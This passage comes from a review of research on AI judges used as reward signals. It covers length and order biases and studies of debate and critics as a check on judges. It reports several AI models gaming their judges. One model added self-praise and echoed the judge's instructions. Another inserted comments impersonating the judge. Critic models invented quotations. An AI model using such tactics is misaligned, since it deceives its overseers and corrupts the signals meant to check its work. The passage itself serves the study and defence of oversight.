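Ten of the twelve judges in the same benchmark chose the longer answer more often than people did. On average, the judges chose it in 65% of comparisons and people in 60%, but the gap depended on how much the answers differed in length. When judging overall quality, the judges favored longer answers no more than people did if the lengths differed by less than a quarter. If one answer was at least twice as long, the judges chose it 9 percentage points more often than people did. A training loop that lengthens the generator's answers could therefore make the bias worse as training continues. Longer answers also tend to contain more content, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

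Swapping the order of the answers changed about a third of the verdicts. Judges chose the first answer in both orders 15% of the time and the second in both orders 4% of the time. Asking for an explanation did not solve the problem, because judges explained their mistakes coherently. When a verdict contradicted the human label, people who read only the explanation inferred the judge's verdict 87% of the time and the human label 2% of the time.

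Generators can also learn to address the judge directly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a model that simulates computer environments by predicting what a terminal or website would return for a given command. A judge scores each prediction on five qualities. During training, the model began to add praise to its predictions, such as a note that the operation had succeeded "with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions.

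The developers responded in three ways. First, they had a program check some of the predictions, and weighted the judge's scores and the program's checks nine to one in the reward. Second, they instructed the judge to distinguish content with one right value from open-ended content and to require an exact match for the former, so praise there earned nothing. Third, they gave the judge only the marked prediction, without the model's reasoning, where the model might also praise itself. They report that these measures reduced the problem but give no figures for how much each one contributed.

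### Whether a critic helps

None of the judges described so far had an opposing model to point out flaws in an answer. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems. Two models argue for different answers, and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that the judge can recognise a flaw once an opponent points it out, even if the judge would not have found it alone.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to debate questions about short stories against a copy of itself. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, saw only the debaters' speeches and the passages they quoted. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and the debate continued from both. The researchers scored each speech using the judge's confidence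 at the end of the debate, then trained the model on the pairs of speeches with a variant of DPO.

The judge picked the correct answer 4 percentage points more often after this training, although the debaters' rewards did not use the correct answers. Training a single model to persuade the judge, with no opponent, produced no such gain. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much from the story as before. They were also persuasive to a judge they had not trained against, whereas the tactics of models trained without an opponent transferred much less well to that judge.

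Direct rebuttal added little to the judge's accuracy. Over all stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time after reading one side, 75% after reading speeches from both sides that did not respond to each other, and 77% after reading a debate. Most of the benefit of debate came from seeing the evidence for both answers, which matters less if the judge can already see all the evidence.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied that harder case with programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, lowering the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7 to 10 points. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones,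 and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. These differences plausibly explain when a critic helps, but five combinations are too few to establish that. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

People may make better use of a debate than weaker models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the share of people who chose the correct statement about an unfamiliar technology rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Panels of three to seven AI judges did not significantly improve on their members' initial accuracy.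 In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it.

Those two studies did not train the models, so they cannot show whether a critic keeps a judge reliable while a generator is learning to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). One Gemini model wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems and, as the critic, argued that they were wrong. The judge, a smaller, frozen Gemini model, voted eight times on each solution. The generator's reward was the share $r$ of votes in its favour, and the critic's was $1-r$.

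Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers.

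Some of the extra stability may come from slower training. The runs with a critic used a quarter of the usual learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the generator, so the generator changed less in each step. Slower training would mean the generator took longer to exploit the judge, but it does not obviously explain the higher peak.

Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions side by side, as in a preference pair. The generator learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge's choices depended on things other than correctness. A second solution is therefore not a substitute for an argument against the first. The critic also had to learn, because frozen critics did no better than no critic.

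The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, so the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They expect the players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them, and they acknowledge that a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. When the judge could not reason, the critic invented quotations and accused the generator of misreading the question, even under the word limit. Letting the generator reply kept that judge accurate for longer, although the replies relied on capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics.
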